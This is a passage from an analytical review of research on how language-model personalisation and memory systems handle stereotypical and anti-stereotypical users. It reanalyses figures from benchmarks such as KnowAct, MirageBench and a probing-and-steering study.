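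This bears on whether the accuracy gap in PersonaMem-v2 comes from stereotyped guesses or from unequal clues, which that paper left open. The user's group is equally visible at both indirect levels, but GPT-5 rewrote the clues for the inferential level under a rule that a perceptive reader should need one step of reasoning to infer the preference. The smaller difference after rewriting suggests that the original clues were fainter for anti-stereotypical preferences. The virtual temple fits this, since it could easily be a museum exhibit. But models also recalled more at the inferential level, so guesses could affect fewer answers. That could also explain the smaller difference, so the evidence only leans towards unequal clues.

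### Utilisation by kind of preference

Feng and colleagues report the average of the utilisation rates at the three levels. The gap in the last column is the stereotypical rate minus the anti-stereotypical one.

| System | Stereotypical | Neutral | Anti-stereotypical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 21.8% | 11.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 34.4% | 32.3% | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 64.9% | 51.6% | 56.1% | 8.8 |
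| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 66.3% | 57.1% | 67.0% | −0.7 |
| Mem0 with GPT-4o-mini | 55.0% | 58.4% | 63.7% | −8.7 |

Feng and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini without a memory system has a gap in favour of stereotypical preferences, and they compare this to the findings of both PersonaMem papers. According to Jiang and colleagues' comparison, only the second PersonaMem benchmark has stereotypical and anti-stereotypical preferences. The gap reverses with 10 of the 12 memory systems, and Feng and colleagues suggest that "retrieved memory overrides model priors". The exceptions are BM25, with 20.8% for stereotypical and 18.0% for anti-stereotypical preferences, and Zep, with 25.9% and 5.8%.

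The averages for GPT-4o-mini hide how few preferences it recalled from indirect conversations. The appendix gives enough detail to recover the counts.

| Level | Stereotypical: acted on / recalled | Anti-stereotypical: acted on / recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 39 of 198 (20%) | 49 of 213 (23%) |
| Incidental | 4 of 23 (17%) | 0 of 9 (0%) |
| Inferential | 7 of 30 (23%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| All levels pooled | 50 of 251 (20%) | 50 of 232 (22%) |

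Two thirds of the anti-stereotypical average of 11.0% comes from 19 recalled preferences. If the model had acted on one more preference at each indirect level, the average would have been 18.0%. When every recalled preference counts equally, the gap disappears.

Pooling also has a drawback, because about four fifths or more of the recalled preferences are explicit, and we expect the smallest gap there. At the indirect levels alone, GPT-4o-mini acted on 11 of 53 stereotypical preferences and 1 of 19 anti-stereotypical ones. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine. GPT-4o-mini may rely on stereotypes when preferences are expressed indirectly, but there is too little data to tell.

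Zep's result is even more fragile. Its stereotypical average includes a 50% rate at the incidental level, where it recalled four preferences and acted on two. When the levels are pooled, Zep acted on 13 of 141 stereotypical preferences (9%) and 24 of 144 anti-stereotypical ones (17%), so it is no longer an exception. BM25 is still an exception, but only barely, acting on 22% of stereotypical preferences and 21% of anti-stereotypical ones.

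### Gemini's gap is better supported

Gemini recalled far more preferences, so its rates are much steadier. Its utilisation gap was about 2 points at the explicit level (79.8% and 77.7%) and 12 points at both the incidental and inferential levels. The incidental rates were 57.3% and 45.0%, based on 157 recalled stereotypical preferences and 140 anti-stereotypical ones. Both 12-point gaps are a little over twice their standard errors, but they are not independent findings because the same preferences appear at both levels.

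Because the behaviour tests are identical at every level, the explicit results can be used to check whether one kind of preference is harder to act on. Gemini acted on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical preferences about equally well when the user had stated them. A gap opened only when the evidence became indirect. Any model that gives some weight to a demographic prior, including an ideal model, should show such a gap. Gemini's results are therefore decent evidence that it uses a demographic prior, but they can't establish that it uses the prior too much.

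Claude acted on anti-stereotypical preferences more often at the explicit level (87% against 81%) and on stereotypical ones more often at the incidental level (57% against 50%). These differences largely cancel out, leaving an average gap of almost zero, and either could be noise.

Gemini and Claude acted on neutral preferences least often, although these should fall between the other two kinds if demographic guesses explained the differences. Gemini acted on only 65% of neutral preferences even when the user had stated them. Some neutral preferences probably make little difference to an answer. For example, one neutral user values quiet mornings with tea and asks for a small gift to make mornings nicer, and many assistants would suggest tea even without knowing this.

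How often health and therapy preferences are used also depends on the model. Feng and colleagues stress that systems use these preferences least, which is worrying because ignoring an allergy can do harm. This is true of Mem0, at 45% for health and 38% for therapy, but Claude used them more than any other kind, at 71% for each.

### Preferences the models could not recall

The utilisation rate excludes preferences that a model failed to recall, although a demographic guess would matter most for these. The published rates can be used to calculate how often each model passed the behaviour test on those preferences.

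| Model | Stereotypical | Neutral | Anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79 of 436 (18%) | 105 of 520 (20%) | 89 of 524 (17%) |
| GPT-4o | 62 of 223 (28%) | 70 of 240 (29%) | 37 of 253 (15%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40 of 111 (36%) | 35 of 118 (30%) | 46 of 165 (28%) |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 56 of 138 (41%) | 60 of 154 (39%) | 51 of 176 (29%) |

GPT-4o-mini passed almost as often on stereotypical preferences it couldn't recall (18%) as on those it could (20%). So much of its utilisation rate probably reflects passes it would have got without remembering the preference. This is another reason not to read much into its gap.

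The three stronger models passed more often on unrecalled preferences that were stereotypical than on those that were anti-stereotypical, most clearly GPT-4o, with a difference of 13 points. Guessing from the user's group would produce this pattern, which the utilisation rate doesn't capture. But GPT-4o and Claude passed about as often on neutral preferences as on stereotypical ones, which suggests another cause. Anti-stereotypical preferences may be more unusual, so answers aimed at something else rarely satisfy them by chance. The models may also have picked up some information about a preference that they couldn't report when asked.

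### What the behaviour judge compares

In the behaviour test, the judge is given the preference and two answers to the same request, one from the system with its memory and one from the same underlying model without memory. The system passes if its answer seems to take the preference into account in a way that the no-memory answer does not, even if it doesn't mention the preference.

This design avoids giving credit for a generic answer, but it also fails a good answer with memory if the answer without memory suited the user equally well. Suppose a system acts on 60% of the recalled preferences of each kind, and the no-memory answer already suits 20% of the stereotypical ones and 5% of the anti-stereotypical ones. If the judge fails all of those cases, the measured rates are 48% for stereotypical preferences and 57% for anti-stereotypical ones. This 9-point reversal would look just like Mem0's,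 although the system treated both kinds alike.

Nobody knows whether default answers suit stereotypical preferences more often than anti-stereotypical ones. The no-memory model isn't told the user's group, but many of the personas are North American, and a stereotypically American taste may well be close to what these models suggest to everyone. Feng and colleagues didn't score the no-memory answers because that would have meant comparing them with themselves. They could instead ask the judge whether each no-memory answer suits the preference, without comparing it to another answer, which would resolve the question.

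The comparison can also favour stereotypical preferences. A system with access to the history can infer the user's group and guess their preference from a stereotype, while the no-memory model has nothing to infer the group from. A correct guess then looks the same as a remembered preference. The requests themselves may help atypical users, since someone who asks about a gaming set-up reveals that they play games, whatever their age.

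The judge knew which answer was written with memory, but any bias from this seems a smaller problem. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the answers and removed the labels in 200 cases, the judge reached the same verdict in 95%, and the ten changes split evenly between passes and fails. People also agreed well with the judge on 100 sampled behaviour verdicts. These checks show that the judge applies its rule consistently, but the rule still favours preferences that make a visible difference.

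### Whether memory overrides priors

When the results are pooled, Mem0 still acted on a smaller share of the stereotypical preferences it recalled (273 of 443, or 62%) than of the anti-stereotypical ones (302 of 430, or 70%). But its behaviour scores over all preferences, recalled or not, were almost the same for the two types, at 49.9% and 51.1%. GPT-4o-mini's scores without a memory system were also nearly equal, at 18.8% and 18.4%. Mem0 made the model much better at serving both kinds of user, and there was little sign of a stereotype effect for it to remove.

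The reversal in Mem0's utilisation rate could partly reflect which preferences count as recalled. Mem0 recalled 38% of incidental stereotypical preferences but only 26% of anti-stereotypical ones. If some of the stereotypical "recalls" were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, Mem0 had no stored fact to act on later, which would lower their utilisation rate. The anti-stereotypical preferences it did recall may also have been the clearest ones.

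Feng and colleagues examined the 722 cases, across all kinds of preference, in which Mem0 recalled a preference but didn't act on it. Giving GPT-4o-mini the conversation that contained the preference fixed 31% of these failures, and stating the preference outright fixed another 53%. In the remaining 16%, the model ignored even the outright statement. Only in this last group could a prior have overridden a plain statement, so such overriding can explain only a small part of Mem0's failures. A stereotype could still affect how the model reads an ambiguous conversation, and breaking down the 722 cases by kind of preference would help to show whether it does.

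Other research suggests that the effect of memory depends on what the memory contains. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer questions from the World Values Survey on behalf of real respondents. They measured how often a model's answers were closer to the typical answers of the respondent's group than the respondent's own answers were. About 50% would be normal for people. The average was 66% when the models received a demographic profile and 44% when they received a simulated conversation instead. GPT-5.1's rate dropped from 81% to 32%.

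GPT-5.1's answers also matched the respondents' real ones slightly less well after a conversation than after a profile. The correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.54 for conversations about careers and to 0.57 for those about investment. The model moved away from the group average without getting closer to the individual, so the shift is not clear evidence that conversation weakens a prior. In the career conversations, GPT-5.1 stayed as close to the group after one or three turns as it did with a profile, and moved away only after all five. Qwen2.5-72B stayed close to the group throughout.

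In a preliminary experiment, Zhong and colleagues added "memories" to GPT-5.1's demographic profiles, such as a statement that the user strongly values family. Although these came from the respondent's own survey answers, the share of users pulled towards their group rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. Such values are correlated with group membership, so the model may have treated them as further signs of the group. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) found that adding user profiles to memory changed performance on tests of emotional understanding in 11 of 15 models, usually for the worse, and that the results varied with the user's demographics. An assistant that remembers a user's demographics, such as "retired woman, 76", may therefore stereotype more than one that remembers only a preference, such as a headset.

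KnowAct's memory results may not carry over to newer models either, because all 12 systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) found that Mem0 improved GPT-5.5 the most and Claude Opus 4.8 less, while no memory system it tested reliably helped Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### When a preference should stay out of the answer

A higher utilisation rate is better only if the preference belongs in the answer. In KnowAct's behaviour test, the preference should influence every answer, so an assistant that brought up virtual reality at every opportunity would do very well. *BenchPreS* found that ten models could all recall every preference it tested but still misjudged when to apply them. *PairPref* (2026) pairs a situation where a preference should affect the answer with one where it should not. Gemini 3.5 Flash used the preference in 79% of suitable situations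 and 23% of unsuitable ones, and got both right in 58% of pairs.

Including unsuitable requests would also make KnowAct a better test of stereotyping. If an assistant mentions knitting more often than virtual reality when neither is relevant to the request, the user's age is probably affecting its choice. Using the explicit conversations could rule out the possibility that she stated one hobby more clearly than the other.

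## Unsupported claims about stereotypical and anti-stereotypical users

KnowAct tests what models do with preferences that users have revealed, while MirageBench counts the claims that models make about things users never mentioned. Sun and colleagues gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 users and had another model check the resulting claims against the facts. The models made more unsupported claims about stereotypical users than about anti-stereotypical ones. PersonaMem-v2, where models did best on stereotypical preferences, counts something different, so the two results need not conflict.

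### Three facts and six requests

The model receives the three facts and an instruction to be specific and personalised. The user then makes one of six requests. Three are for a dating profile, a convincing letter of recommendation, and a weekend itinerary for an unfamiliar city. The other three are questions about what the model would buy the user for their birthday with $100, what it thinks their home looks like, and what it thinks stresses them most.

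The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, splits each answer into separate claims about the user and sorts them into four classes.

| Class | Basis of the claim | Example | What the user had revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates a fact | Enjoys rock climbing | Had an amazing time climbing last weekend |
| Reasonable | One common-sense step from a fact | Might be a night owl | Was still watching anime at 4 a.m. |
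| Stereotype | An association with a group or job | Has a modern, functional apartment | Is a software engineer |
| Fabricated | None | Wants to meet someone who shares their passion for adventure | Goes climbing and has a cat |

The last two classes count as over-inference:

over-inference rate = (stereotype claims + fabricated claims) / all claims

To check the judge, a human annotator labelled 400 claims, 100 from each class, without seeing the judge's labels. The annotator and the judge agreed on 89.8% of the claims (kappa 0.863), and on 95% when the only question was whether a claim was over-inference. The most common disagreement, 13 of 41, was between stereotype and fabrication. For example, a model claimed that a user who knits, keeps a rare parrot and improvises on the piano spends time in coffee houses. The judge labelled this a stereotype and the annotator labelled it a fabrication.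 The over-inference rate is therefore more reliable than its split between stereotype and fabrication.

### More invention than stereotyping

Every model over-inferred often, from 35.1% of claims for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. On average, 31.1% of a model's claims were fabricated and 10.5% were stereotypes, so about three quarters of over-inference had no recognisable link to a group. The request also made a large difference. (Small mismatches in the sums below come from rounding.)

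| Request | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday gift | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |
| Dating profile | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Weekend itinerary | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Source of stress | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Letter of recommendation | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Description of home | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |

A model can choose a gift based on a stated hobby, such as a chalk bag for a climber. The facts about a user usually don't mention their home, so their job may be the only clue, and stereotyping is most common in answers about the home. Letters of recommendation need achievements, and the models invented some, such as mentoring junior colleagues.

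These rates depend on a strict rule that the request itself is not evidence, so the judge counts "is planning a weekend trip" as fabricated even when the user has just asked for a weekend itinerary. If a user asks what the model thinks their home looks like, the guess they invited also counts as fabricated, even if it includes "probably". Sun and colleagues accept that the rates are an upper bound for requests that presuppose something about the user. The 41.6% average across models is therefore a poor estimate of how often assistants mislead people. The comparison between groups of users is more reliable because every group made the same requests.

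### Fewer unsupported claims about atypical users

| Users | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 12.7% | 32.1% | 44.8% |
| Neutral | 12.0% | 31.8% | 43.9% |
| Anti-stereotypical | 7.6% | 29.4% | 37.0% |

The gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical users is 7.8 points, and it appears in all 12 models, ranging from 4.0 points for GPT-5.4-nano to 10.5 for Gemini 3 Flash. These results are not fully independent, because every model received the same facts about the same people. If a few anti-stereotypical users happened to reveal unusually informative facts, all 12 rates would fall together. The variation between models therefore doesn't measure how much the gap would change with another 150 users.

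Sun and colleagues see the gap as a sign that stereotypes drive part of the over-inference. The breakdown by type of claim supports this interpretation. The share of stereotype claims is 40% lower for anti-stereotypical users than for stereotypical users, while the share of fabricated claims is only 8% lower. An unusual fact may block a stereotype. For example, a model may not infer that a kindergarten teacher is gentle and loves crafts if the teacher mentions a 500-pound deadlift.

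Unusual facts may also give the model more to say, but this probably explains only a small part of the fall in stereotype claims from 12.7% to 7.6%. Derek Park's deadlift and hand-knitted scarf, for example, could fill most of a dating profile. The extra grounded claims would make every other class a smaller share of the total, even if the model stereotyped him as much as anyone else. But they would shrink stereotype and fabricated claims in the same proportion. If they explained the whole 8% fall in fabricated claims, they would lower stereotype claims only to 11.6%.

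Dilution could explain more if the judge also labelled claims about the two groups differently. If dilution reduced both classes by 17%, to 10.5% and 26.5%, the judge would have to label 2.9 points' worth of stereotype claims as fabricated, more than a quarter of them, to produce the published figures. It might do this because a group association is harder to recognise in such an unusual person. In the human check, after weighting the sample to match the full set, the judge labelled as fabricated about one in ten of the claims that the annotator called stereotypes. It would have to do so far more often for anti-stereotypical users, which is possible but seems unlikely. The check did not compare the groups.

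A model sees only the three facts, so any difference in its claims has to come from them. Neutral users probably reveal facts about as ordinary as those of stereotypical users, and the models stereotyped the two groups almost equally often, with neutral users slightly behind. This suggests that the models stereotype by default and do it less when a fact stands out, much as Grundy kept its defaults until a reader contradicted them. The similar rates count against the idea that a fact which fits a stereotype causes extra stereotyping. This comparison can't separate blocking from dilution, because ordinary facts also give a model less to write about.

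The groups also differ in ways unrelated to stereotypes. For example, some jobs may suggest a certain kind of home more strongly than others. Derek's scarf was for his girlfriend, so his facts reveal his relationship status, but a model would have to guess Alex Chen's. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the anti-stereotypical users are not a matched control and call them a "stress test" instead. That name is odd because this group has the lowest over-inference rate.

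The existing data could partly explain why stereotypes make up a smaller share of the claims about anti-stereotypical users, but Sun and colleagues report only the shares for each group, not the number of claims per answer. If anti-stereotypical users get fewer stereotype claims per answer, something is blocking the stereotypes. If they get the same number in a longer list, the other claims are diluting the share. A new experiment could also describe the same kindergarten teacher in two versions that differ by one fact. The teacher would have just finished making a scarf in one version and competing in weightlifting in the other, with both described in equal detail.

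### A claim can be right without being grounded

If an assistant that knows nothing about the hobbies of the two retired 76-year-old women describes both as keen knitters, an accuracy test would score the claim as right for the woman who knits and wrong for the one who plays virtual-reality games. MirageBench would count it as a stereotype both times, because neither woman had said anything to support it.

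Guessing from demographics raises accuracy for typical users and adds to over-inference for everyone. It could produce both the higher accuracy on stereotypical preferences in PersonaMem-v2 and many of the stereotype claims in MirageBench. It would not by itself produce a gap between groups in MirageBench, which counts correct and incorrect guesses the same way. That gap must come from differences between the groups in how often the models guess or how much else they say.

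Research on hallucination, where language models produce false or unsupported statements, uses the same two standards. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) explains that a test of faithfulness to a source can flag a true statement that the source doesn't contain, while a test of factual correctness would accept it. Sun and colleagues chose faithfulness because a deployed assistant has no access to the user's true profile. This is a sensible way to test whether a model stays within the limits of its evidence, but it reveals little about which users are affected by false claims.

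Anti-stereotypical users could get fewer unsupported claims but more false ones. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that stereotyped guesses are right 60% of the time for stereotypical users and 10% of the time for anti-stereotypical users. Per 100 claims about each kind of user, about 5 of the 12.7 stereotype claims about stereotypical users would be false, compared with about 7 of the 7.6 about anti-stereotypical users.

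The judge compared each claim with the user's profile and rated it correct, incorrect, partially correct or unverifiable. Sun and colleagues don't report these ratings by group, so it is not yet known whether anti-stereotypical users received more false claims. Many claims would be unverifiable anyway, since the profiles don't cover details such as the lighting in someone's living room.

The only published error rates, 0.7% to 4.6%, come from a separate test in which the models listed what they could infer and gave their reasons. Sun and colleagues contrast these rates with the 41.6% over-inference rate and conclude that the models can infer more accurately than they do in practice. This comparison is unfair because the error rates count false claims, while the over-inference rate counts unsupported claims, many of which may be true.

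### Labelling stored facts as stated or inferred

An unsupported guess matters more if the assistant stores it. In a pilot with two users, Sun and colleagues had each model update a memory over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 ended with an average of 125 inferred attributes per user. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" for a user who later described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The models were instructed to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, which encouraged the memories to grow, but it seems GPT-5.5 should have reconsidered this entry.

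Stored memories in real use appear to be better supported. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about its users. GPT-4o rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One weakly supported memory was "User likes Nirvana", saved after someone asked for similar bands. Real chats also produce errors that MirageBench's tidy first-person facts would rarely cause. Language Interaction Lab (2026) found that 53.9% of 1,225 faulty attributes extracted by models were overgeneralisations, such as "user is learning French" after a single translation request.

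Sun and colleagues propose that a memory system label each item as stated by the user, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence. The assistant would treat items without a link as hypotheses. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) similarly distinguishes memories, which a system extracts from what the user wrote, from inferences, which are conclusions drawn from those facts.

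Labelling guesses has an advantage over deleting them, because some are useful. In *BehaviorMem* (2026), a benchmark built on shopping records, removing inferred user characteristics slightly lowered recall, from 0.443 to 0.432, on the part that tests inference. Sun and colleagues go too far when they write that eliminating over-inference would mean eliminating personalisation, since 58% of the claims in their own data were grounded or reasonable.

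The labels were not tested. To work, a label has to be correct, survive when the system condenses its memory, and change what the assistant does. Models can't be trusted to label their own claims. Qwen3-8B classed 13.0% of its claims as over-inference, while the judge classed 48.7% that way. Kimi K2.5 classed 58.2% of its claims as over-inference, and the judge 43.1%. A separate labeller would probably do better.

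Models can also lose track of how certain a claim was when they store it. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) had two Claude models compress notes that included how certain each claim was. The models preserved the certainty about 15 points more often when it was in a labelled field than when it was in a bracketed remark, but even the better model lost it 44% of the time under tight limits.

Evidence is mixed on whether labels affect how assistants use information. In *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026), Zhan, Guo and colleagues gave AI agents memories that came from someone other than the user and should not have triggered an action. The agents acted wrongly in 50.3% of cases when nothing indicated the source, 40.5% when the wording mentioned it, and 5.8% when the memory had an explicit label. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), Kwon found that some models in other scenarios ignored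 an "unverified" tag and responded more to tentative wording. Zhan and colleagues' labels determined what an agent was permitted to do, which may be why they worked better than a general warning.

*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of the proposal itself. Its system stores preferences as hypotheses with confidence scores from 1 to 5 and revises them as evidence arrives. The system beat a version trained on the raw history in eight of nine comparisons. The researchers measured how well the answers suited users but didn't count unsupported claims, so the effect on over-inference is still unknown.

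For atypical users, the link between a stored preference and its evidence could matter more than the label. Suppose an assistant guesses from a woman's age that she likes knitting and stores "likes knitting" as a fact. The next time she asks for something to do, it may count her age twice, once directly and once through the stored preference. If the entry pointed back to her age, the assistant could count her age only once, or ask her what she enjoys.

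## How interests and identity cues change the user a model assumes

In implicit personalisation, a model infers a user's demographic traits from cues in the conversation, such as hobbies, and adapts to them. For example, if a 76-year-old woman often mentions her virtual-reality headset, the model may take her for a young man, and its later guesses about her will then suit a young man.

### Separating interests from identity

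Neplenbroek and colleagues studied this inference with 14,000 conversations built from templates. Each has an introduction followed by six rounds in which the user asks for advice about a food, drink, hobby or character trait. In the introduction, the user either claims membership of one of 13 demographic groups ("Hello, I'm a 16-year-old") or gives no demographic information. The topics are either neutral or all taken from one group's list of stereotypes.

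| Introduction | Topics | Conversations | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity | Neutral | 250 | What does the model assume by default? |
| No identity | Stereotypes of one group | 3,000 | Does it infer the group from interests? |
| States a group | Neutral | 3,250 | Does it retain what the user said? |
| States a group | Stereotypes of another group | 7,500 | Do interests override what the user said? |

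Neplenbroek and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, small open models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. They used four methods to measure what identity each model assumed the user had at several points in each conversation.

The first measure is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the user's group from the numbers a model computes internally. To train it, the researchers gave the model each introduction followed by an unfinished sentence such as "I think the race of this user is". The probe could also answer "no information". It classified the introductions perfectly in the later layers of every model. The researchers then applied it to the rest of the conversation.

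The second measure, surprisal, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word. They compared the surprisal of each group's name as the next word of the same sentence and recorded the group with the lowest. This measure has no "no information" option, so they recorded a group even when the model gave every group a low probability. For example, they would record "Asian" if the model gave it a probability of 2% and every other group 1%.

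The other two measures use the model's answers. One uses direct questions, such as "What is my race?" The other uses indirect requests that depend on identity, such as asking for a story about visiting a festival from the user's culture. A keyword search counts an answer for a group only if the answer names that group and no other. The search misses some adaptation, such as replying in Spanish to a Hispanic user, so these counts are probably too low.

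### What models infer from interests alone

The table shows how often the probe chose the stereotyped group at the end of conversations in which users had not stated an identity. The figures in brackets are for neutral topics.

| Topics associated with | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 92.6% (35.6%) | 20.0% (0.1%) | 0% (0%) |
| Men | 71.9% (60.6%) | 10.9% (0.3%) | 10.5% (1.5%) |
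| Asian people | 98.8% (7.4%) | 24.6% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Black people | 87.0% (28.1%) | 13.2% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Hispanic people | 89.0% (0%) | 53.8% (0%) | 5.4% (0%) |
| White people | 26.3% (7.9%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Teenagers | 41.8% (0%) | 20.3% (0%) | 0.6% (0%) |
| Older adults | 21.2% (0%) | 0.6% (0%) | 2.0% (0%) |
| High socio-economic status | 66.1% (19.3%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Low socio-economic status | 85.8% (77.0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

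The changes are more informative than the levels, at least for Gemma. Its probe assigned a gender to 96% of users who had discussed only neutral topics such as bread and films, and classed all of them as children. The probe was trained on greetings and evidently doesn't transfer well to conversations about food.

The probe may also respond to the topic instead of the user. A model's internal representation of miso soup probably overlaps with its representation of an Asian person, even if the model assumes nothing about who is eating the soup. Answers to indirect questions help check this. After Hispanic-associated topics, Llama named Hispanic people in 34% of its indirect answers, compared with none after neutral topics. For Asian-associated topics, the share rose from 2% to 26%. When one user who had discussed such topics asked for the festival story, Llama wrote about Korean street food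 and K-pop.

Gemma's answers match its probe results less closely. Gemma named women twice as often after female-associated topics (40% against 20%), but it named the stereotyped race in at most 1% of cases. When the user had stated their race and then discussed neutral topics, Gemma named that race in 58% of indirect answers, so it isn't generally unwilling to mention race. Either Gemma mentions a guessed race less readily than a stated one, or the probe overstates what Gemma has inferred.

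When asked directly, no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2.4% of its answers, so users can't find out what a model has inferred just by asking it.

Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that a model should stay neutral until users say who they are. Under Bayes' rule, though, six questions in a row about Asian food and hobbies should raise the odds that the user is Asian, so the inference alone is not an error. Their argument for neutrality is closer to Cao and Banaji's fairness principle, which holds that some inferences are wrong even when they are statistically sound.

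### When interests override a stated identity

If a man says that he is a man, his interest in clothing design should barely affect what the model assumes about his gender. Conversations in which users state their identity are therefore a better test of over-reliance on stereotypes than an accuracy gap, which can arise from weak evidence alone.

Gender was the identity that stereotypes overrode most consistently across the models. Each cell below gives the probe's rate for the stated gender, then its rate for the stereotyped gender.

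| User and topics | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, male-associated topics | 69% / 29% | 55% / 39% | 2% / 6% |
| Man, female-associated topics | 56% / 41% | 61% / 29% | 42% / 0% |
| Non-binary person, female-associated topics | 37% / 60% | 89% / 1% | 31% / 0% |
| Non-binary person, male-associated topics | 27% / 56% | 77% / 20% | 19% / 13% |

After neutral topics, Gemma's probe identified the stated gender at least 85% of the time and Llama's at least 91%, so the stereotypes had a clear effect. OLMo's figures are low partly because it retains the stated gender poorly. Its probe identified only 9% of women as women even after neutral topics.

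The probe and surprisal sometimes give different results. Llama's probe almost always identified non-binary users correctly after female-associated topics, but "female" had the lowest surprisal in 74% of those conversations. "Non-binary" is a rarer term, so its surprisal may be high whatever the model has inferred.

The effect of topics on the assumed race depended on the model. In Gemma, Asian-, Black- or Hispanic-associated topics outweighed the stated race in eight of nine combinations. For example, the probe classed 74% of Black users who raised Hispanic-associated topics as Hispanic and 24% as Black. White-associated topics had little effect. Llama mostly retained the stated race, except for white users. After Asian-associated topics, its probe classed 54% of white users as Asian, up from 25% after neutral topics.

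Age and socio-economic status were more stable. Gemma's probe matched the stated age in 61% to 100% of cases and the stated status in at least 83%. The largest error was in OLMo. Its probe classified 91% of teenagers as children when they raised childish topics, but it had already misclassified 65% this way after neutral topics.

Users saw fewer of these errors. When men raised female-associated topics, 46% of Gemma's indirect answers named men and 9% named women, so about one in six of the answers that named either was wrong. The error rate was higher for non-binary users, at nearly half of the answers that named either their stated gender or the stereotyped one. For race, Gemma mostly stopped mentioning the stated group. It had answered the direct question correctly for 72% of Black users after neutral topics, but for only 18% to 34% after topics associated with another race.

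These conversations are extreme because every topic comes from the same list. Real users mix stereotypical and anti-stereotypical interests, which should shift the model's assumptions about them in different directions. Larger and newer models may also retain a stated identity better.

### Steering towards the stated identity

As a remedy, Neplenbroek and colleagues changed the models' internal state while they answered the test questions. They took the probe's weights for the user's stated group, multiplied them by a strength *N* and added the result at ten of the later layers:

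new internal state = old internal state + *N* × probe weights for the stated group

They chose *N* separately for each model by checking text quality, and settled on 1 for Llama, 2 for OLMo and 200 for Gemma, whose probe weights were about 100 times smaller.

Steering often worked very well. For men who had raised female-associated topics, "male" had the lowest surprisal in 51% of Gemma's conversations before steering and in all of them afterwards. The share of indirect answers that named men rose from 46% to 81%, and the share that named women fell to zero. For white users who had raised Hispanic-associated topics, the share of OLMo's indirect answers that named their stated race rose from 12% to 91%.

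Neplenbroek and colleagues report that after steering, the stated group had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations, but for non-binary users of Llama the figure was 53% to 55%. Llama's indirect answers also named these users' gender slightly less often than before steering.

The method worked less well for users who had not stated an identity. Steering towards "no information" made Llama name the stereotyped group more often. After Hispanic-associated topics, for example, the share of answers naming that group rose from 34% to 42%. The "no information" class was trained on plain greetings, so steering towards it may make the model's state look more like the start of a chat without removing the assumption. In Gemma, the same steering lowered mentions of the stereotyped gender by only 5 to 7 points. Too much steering also ruins the text. In one example, Gemma's story became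 garbled repetition at high values of *N*.

Even when steering works, it may not improve personalisation. In the same example, a man who had discussed clothing design asked for a story about his favourite hobby, and Gemma, steered towards "male", wrote about a man named Michael tending tomato plants. The answer would count as a success because of its pronouns, even if the user had never mentioned gardening. Steering towards a group could also strengthen that group's stereotypes. A simpler remedy, which Neplenbroek and colleagues did not test, would be to repeat the user's introduction just before the request. This would also work for models whose internal state is not public.

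### Recommendations for users who state or imply their race

An assumed identity matters more when it affects important advice. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) asked seven chatbots to recommend universities to American school-leavers, and neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago to people moving there for work. Some of the roughly 120,000 requests gave no sign of race, some used a few phrases from a dialect, and some mentioned a job, club or hobby that the models themselves associated with a race. Others ended by stating the user's race, as in "Keep in mind that I am Black."

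They then looked up what share of the residents or students in each recommended place were of the user's race. These are the average shares for the neighbourhoods GPT-4o recommended.

| Signal of race | White users | Black users | Hispanic users | Asian users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 12.5% | 35.2% | 10.6% |
| Dialect | 38.1% | 12.5% | 35.7% | 10.4% |
| Associated job or hobby | 41.0% | 19.7% | 41.6% | 14.3% |
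| Explicit statement | 39.2% | 34.1% | 47.1% | 15.2% |

Explicitly stating a user's race had a large effect on recommendations for Black and Hispanic users and no effect on those for white users, which resembled the default ones. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that removing every sign of race from a request eliminates stereotyping but leaves a default that suits white users best.

A user who writes "keep in mind" is asking the model to consider race, so they may welcome a change in its recommendations. But the recommendations can still leave out most of the places where the group lives. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, compared with over half for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A Black user who wanted a largely Black neighbourhood would have learned of very few from Llama.

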